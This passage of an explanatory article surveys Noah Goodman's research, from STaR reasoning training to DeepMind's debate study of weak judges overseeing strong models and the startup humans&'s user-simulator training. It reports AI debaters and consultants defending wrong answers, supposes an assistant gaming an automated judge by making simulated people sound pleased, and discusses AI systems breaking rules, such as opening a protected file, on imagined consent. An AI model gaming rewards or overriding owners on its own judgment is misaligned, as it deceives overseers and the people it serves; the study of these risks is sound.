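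| GPT-J with STaR, no hints | 68.8% |
| GPT-J with STaR, with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, about 30 times larger, trained on answers alone | 73.0% |

The smaller model nearly matched one 30 times its size, although the larger model had not been trained to reason. People score 89% on the same test. On grade-school math problems, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 5.8% to only 10.7%, and the hints made little difference.

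The filter checks only the answer, so bad reasoning can get through. A random guess is right a fifth of the time on a five-choice question and half the time on a yes-or-no question. Zelikman and colleagues found cases where the model asserted, without explanation, that the correct answer had the property in question. The method also needs a model that can already reason a little, and it failed with the older GPT-2 even on arithmetic. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that this kind of training often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

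### From STaR to reinforcement learning

Developers now train reasoning models mainly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. This is part of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into a usable assistant or reasoner. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program checks the answers. An update then makes the steps in successful attempts more likely and, usually, those in failed attempts less likely. The updated model makes the next attempts.

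STaR is a rough version of this. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the direction in which to change the model is

$$\nabla J = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)\,\nabla \log p(\hat r_i, \hat y_i \mid x_i)\big]$$

where $x_i$ is a question, $y_i$ its correct answer, and $\hat r_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the model's reasoning and answer. The term $\mathbb{1}(\hat y_i = y_i)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so failed attempts drop out, just as they do in STaR's second step.

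The early methods stopped improving after a few rounds. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues credit the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 with showing that a fairly simple form of reinforcement learning could go much further. In a January 2025 post, Goodman jokingly congratulated OpenAI on "(independently)" finding some of the core ideas behind STaR. The post is not evidence that OpenAI built on his group's work.

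In 2024 the lab published two extensions of STaR. Quiet-STaR trained a model to reason silently while predicting ordinary text, and Stream of Search trained a model to write out its search for a solution, including its mistakes. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) proposed using STaR's loop to teach models such search strategies more generally.

### Why some models improve and others do not

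Gandhi and colleagues, including Goodman, asked why the same reinforcement learning helps some models much more than others. They compared two small models of about 3 billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-3B and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, on Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, a player given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

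Both models started with similarly low scores. After 250 training steps, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Gandhi and colleagues traced the gap to four behaviors, which Qwen showed more often even before training:

- verification, or checking a result
- backtracking, or abandoning an approach that is not working
- subgoal setting, or breaking the problem into steps
- backward chaining, or working from the target back to the given numbers

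They then tested whether these behaviors caused the improvement. Before reinforcement learning, they briefly trained Llama on sample solutions, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, that displayed chosen behaviors. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. It did equally well when the sample solutions displayed the behaviors but all reached wrong answers. When the samples contained only filler of the same length, Llama stayed at about 30–35%, so longer output alone did not help.

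Reinforcement learning strengthened backtracking and verification in the primed model but weakened the other two behaviors. The likely reason is that it can amplify only behaviors that already appear in successful attempts, so it cannot strengthen backtracking in a model that never backtracks. In another experiment, Llama again caught up with Qwen after training on 8.3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of mathematical writing rich in the four behaviors. Training on similar writing without those behaviors helped little.

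These controls are good evidence that the behaviors matter in Countdown. It is less certain that they matter elsewhere, because the experiments used one game and small models. Gandhi and colleagues expect different behaviors to matter in coding or creative writing.

### Google DeepMind

In March 2024, Goodman announced on X that he had taken a part-time role at Google DeepMind, working on AI safety and alignment. His LawZero biography lists him as a research scientist at DeepMind since 2024, focusing on AI safety and post-training, while the Singapore Conference on AI's April 2025 page for him lists him as a research engineer. The LawZero biography does not specify what role, if any, he has at LawZero.

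Goodman later left DeepMind and has since co-founded a new company. His X profile lists DeepMind as a former employer but gives no dates. A paper from June 2025 still lists DeepMind as his affiliation.

### Can weak judges supervise strong models?

Much post-training depends on people judging a model's answers, which gets harder as models become more capable than their judges. Researchers in scalable oversight look for ways to solve this problem. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes their aim as letting a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner, in the hope that lies are easier to expose than to defend.

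Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested this with language models as both debaters and judges. Goodman was one of 11 authors, all at DeepMind. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions, and with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help. In the main tests, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. The debaters and consultants were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. They used 128 questions from each of nine tasks.

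| Type of task | Debate compared with consultancy | Debate compared with direct answering |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, with the article hidden from the judge | Better | Better, except for the weakest judge |
| Math, science, logic and general knowledge | Better | Slightly better for GPT-3.5, no clear difference for Gemini 1.0 Pro, worse for the weakest and strongest judges |
| Questions with images | Better | No clear difference |

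Debate therefore helped most when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. The small gain for GPT-3.5 is weak evidence because it was barely statistically significant and was one of many comparisons. Consultancy is also easy to beat when the consultant is wrong half the time.

In a second set of tests, the consultant or one of the debaters chose which answer to defend. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they were somewhat less accurate when the chosen answer was right, but much better at noticing when it was wrong. Noticing wrong answers matters in training because a judge who accepts a model's mistakes would reinforce them. Judges were slightly more accurate when the debaters were more skilled, while extra rounds of debate made no significant difference.

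Kenton and colleagues called the results weakly promising. They tested only debates between existing models, whereas the theory concerns models trained to win debates. They also used no human judges, and developers had already trained the debaters to be honest, which may have put whichever debater had to defend a falsehood at a disadvantage. They said the most immediate next step was to train debaters on the judges' verdicts.

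### Describing people's values in words

Oversight is even harder when the judges disagree for good reasons, for example about whether a joke is offensive. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) is about how to represent such differences. Taylor Sorensen did the work as an intern at DeepMind, and Goodman was one of nine authors.

In their method, one language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values behind them, called a value profile. A second model uses only this profile to predict the person's other ratings. For example, it might predict that a person would rate refusing a vaccine as moral if their profile stresses individual liberty, and as immoral if it stresses the collective good.

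Sorensen and colleagues measured how much the profile reduced the second model's prediction error, and compared this with the reduction from showing the model the original ratings. Suppose the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the ratings and 0.85 with the profile. The profile then preserves 0.15/0.20, or 75%, of the useful information. In the study, profiles preserved over 70% on each of the four large datasets, which cover political opinions, hate speech, offensive chatbot replies and moral judgments. Profiles also predicted ratings better than demographic information did in four of the five datasets that included demographics. The exception was a survey of political opinions, where knowing someone's party or ideology helped a great deal.

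Like the lab's earlier work on inferring preferences from choices, this method can predict what people do without being right about why. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values could explain the same ratings, and that people may not want a machine to infer their values. One advantage of a written profile is that the person it describes can read and correct it.

### Agreements that people would have made

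In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that when people's interests conflict, an AI system should do what those people would agree to under fair conditions. This is a form of contractualism, a family of theories that base moral rules on agreement. Goodman was one of the paper's 12 authors, along with Tenenbaum and several philosophers.

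The obstacle is cost, because nobody can convene everyone affected by each decision. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems use cheaper substitutes, such as following an established rule or simulating the negotiation. They call this "resource-rational", a term for making good use of limited time and computing power. Goodman had helped develop that idea in psychology with Thomas Griffiths and Falk Lieder. The system should choose the method $m$ that maximizes

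$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i} \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\Big]$$

where $x_m$ is the outcome that the method leads to, $\Delta u_i$ is how much person $i$ gains from it, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Multiplying the gains favors outcomes that benefit everyone. Suppose a rule costs nothing to follow and gives two people gains of 4 and 1, for a product of 4. A simulated negotiation would find an outcome with gains of 3 and 3, for a product of 9. If the simulation costs 2, it is worth running, because 9 − 2 is more than 4. If it costs 6, the rule is better.

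In a small experiment, Levine and colleagues gave four language models cases in which breaking a rule might benefit everyone, such as opening a protected file when its owner is out of reach. Models told to follow rules used little computing but did badly on the hard cases. Models told to simulate a negotiation got nearly everything right but used the most computing. Models told to choose between the two methods fell in between. However, the researchers had decided the correct answers by asking what a negotiation would produce, which partly explains why simulated negotiation did so well.

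A more basic objection is that imagined consent is not consent, because the owner of the file never gets a chance to refuse. A system that misjudges the owner's wishes will break the rule exactly when it is needed. Levine and colleagues allow for consulting real people, especially in new situations that affect many of them, but one question they leave open is how a system should recognize those situations.

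Goodman is also listed as a contributor to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an April 2025 conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee that included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell wrote the first draft, and participants commented on it. The document sets out technical research priorities in three areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, and monitoring systems after their release. It gives Goodman's affiliation as DeepMind, though contributors did not speak for their employers. It does not specify which parts, if any, he wrote or changed.

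## Co-founding humans& (2025–2026)

In autumn 2025, Goodman co-founded humans&, a San Francisco company that trains AI models to work with people over long periods. His four co-founders included Eric Zelikman, his former doctoral student and co-creator of STaR.

Reports differ on the month humans& started. Scale Venture Partners' investor page, *Humans&*, dates the firm's first investment to October 2025, while Trend Hunter's *Humans& Launches Long-Horizon Multi-Agent Models* (2026) puts the launch in about November. These dates may refer to different events, since Ramakrishnan (2026) writes in *Announcing our investment in humans&* that Scale backed the founders before they had found an office.

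The company announced itself on January 20, 2026 with a $480 million seed round, a startup's first major investment. NeuronFeed's *humans&* gives its valuation as $4.48 billion and calls the round one of the largest of its kind. The valuation equals $4 billion plus the new money, so the investors probably bought about 11% of the company. They included the chipmaker Nvidia, Jeff Bezos and Google's venture capital arm. Co-founder Georges Harik and the investment firm SV Angel led the round, according to Trend Hunter. The company's law firm later put the total at over $500 million.

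The other two founders are Andi Peng and Yuchen He. According to *Humans&*, a company profile updated in April 2026, Peng worked on Claude at Anthropic, Zelikman and He worked on Grok at xAI, and Harik was Google's seventh employee. The profile leaves out Goodman, and Ramakrishnan names only Zelikman and Harik as founders. One report calls Goodman an adviser, but most call him a co-founder, as he does himself. Scale Venture Partners lists him among the team's five members but doesn't describe anyone's job.

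The company argues that AI should help people work together rather than replace them. Scale Venture Partners contrasts this approach with training a model to complete a task in a single reply. The models humans& wants to build would help people work out what they want, propose plans, negotiate compromises and remember context between conversations.

### Training with simulated people

Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics because a program can check each answer and a model can try the same problem thousands of times. Conversation lacks both advantages, because a person may need weeks to find out whether advice was good and can't repeat a conversation without remembering the first one.

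The company's answer is a user simulator, a model trained to behave like a person, with which another model can practice. Its simulator is called Persimmon. The method has three steps:

1. The developers train Persimmon to respond as a person would. An ordinary chatbot makes a poor substitute, because its training has taught it to be helpful, patient and clear, and people asking for help are often none of these.
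2. A second model, the assistant, works with simulated people over long stretches.
3. The assistant earns a reward when the simulated people reach their goals.

In simplified form, training adjusts the assistant's parameters $\theta$ to maximize

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{g}\,\mathbb{E}_{h \sim (\pi_\theta,\, S_g)}\big[R(h,g)\big]$$

where $g$ is a goal, $S_g$ is the simulator playing a person with that goal, $\pi_\theta$ is the assistant, $h$ is the whole conversation between them, and $R$ is the reward for how well the conversation served the goal.

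The reward depends on the whole conversation, which can change what the assistant learns to do. In an invented example, someone asks for help planning a trip with three friends. If the assistant writes an itinerary at once, 70% of users like its first reply, but only 40% end up with a plan that all four friends accept. If it first asks about everyone's budget, 50% like its first reply, but 80% end up with an acceptable plan. Rewarding the first reply would teach the assistant to write the itinerary at once, while rewarding the outcome would teach it to ask about budgets first. A company interested in collaboration would therefore want long practice conversations.

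Long conversations also make learning harder. A single reward at the end of 40 replies does not show which of them helped, so the assistant needs many attempts to identify the useful choices. Simulated people make that many attempts practical.

The assistant adapts to a model of its listener, as the speaker does in the rational speech act model. Goodman and Frank wrote the listener's rule in that model by hand, but here a neural network learns how people respond.

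### The first models

The company released Ampersand v0.1 on October 20, 2026, and an assistant called Boba two days later. It has also published results for a teaching model, Ampersand Tutor, and for a version of its simulator called Persimmon Ultra.

The company reports that its training made the model coach people who would rather just have the answer. This is a natural risk of rewarding a model for helping people over the long run, because some people have no goal beyond getting the task done. The company also reports that a rival model scored higher than its own on teamwork, the ability most central to its pitch.

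### Would it work with real people?

The evidence for these models comes from simulated users and automated judges. It can show that training changed a model's behavior, but not that real students learn more or teams work better together. Trials with people would be the natural way to test those outcomes.

A simulator can mislead an assistant even if each of the simulator's replies sounds human. Suppose 70% of confused students admit they are confused and 30% pretend to understand. A simulator that always gives the more common response would be hard to tell from a real student in any one conversation, but an assistant that practiced with it would never encounter a student who pretends. The table compares two ways of tutoring, using invented success rates.

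| What the tutor does | Students who admit confusion | Students who hide it | All students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks "Does that make sense?" | 90% | 20% | 69% |
| Sets a short problem to check | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Training with the simulator would favor the question over setting a problem, 90% to 80%, even though setting a problem works better for the real mix of students. More practice would not correct the mistake, because the simulator would still leave out the missing students.

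Simulated survey answers can lose variety in this way. Nielsen Norman Group's *Synthetic Users vs. Human Respondents* (2026) compared AI-generated respondents with 604 people. Both sets of answers supported the same conclusion, but the AI-generated set contained far fewer distinct responses. A survey is much simpler than a long collaboration, and a simulator built for the purpose may do better than a general model. Still, the finding suggests that developers should check the range of a simulator's behavior as well as how human each reply sounds.

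The assistant can also learn to game the reward. If an automated judge decides whether a simulated person has reached a goal, the assistant can learn to satisfy the judge without helping the person, for example by making the person sound pleased. STaR's filter had a simpler version of this weakness, but its questions had known answers. Success in a collaboration is harder to define, and two people working together may want different things.

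Developers can also give a simulated person a definite goal, whereas real people often have conflicting goals or discover what they want along the way. Goodman's work with Evans and Stuhlmüller dealt with this difficulty. Someone who smokes every day, for example, may wish to quit, but an assistant that learned only from people with clear goals could become good at helping them buy cigarettes instead.

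### Continuing work at Stanford

Goodman has remained a professor at Stanford while working on the company. In autumn 2026 he lectured on AI safety in "Minds and Machines", the university's introductory course on minds, language and computation.
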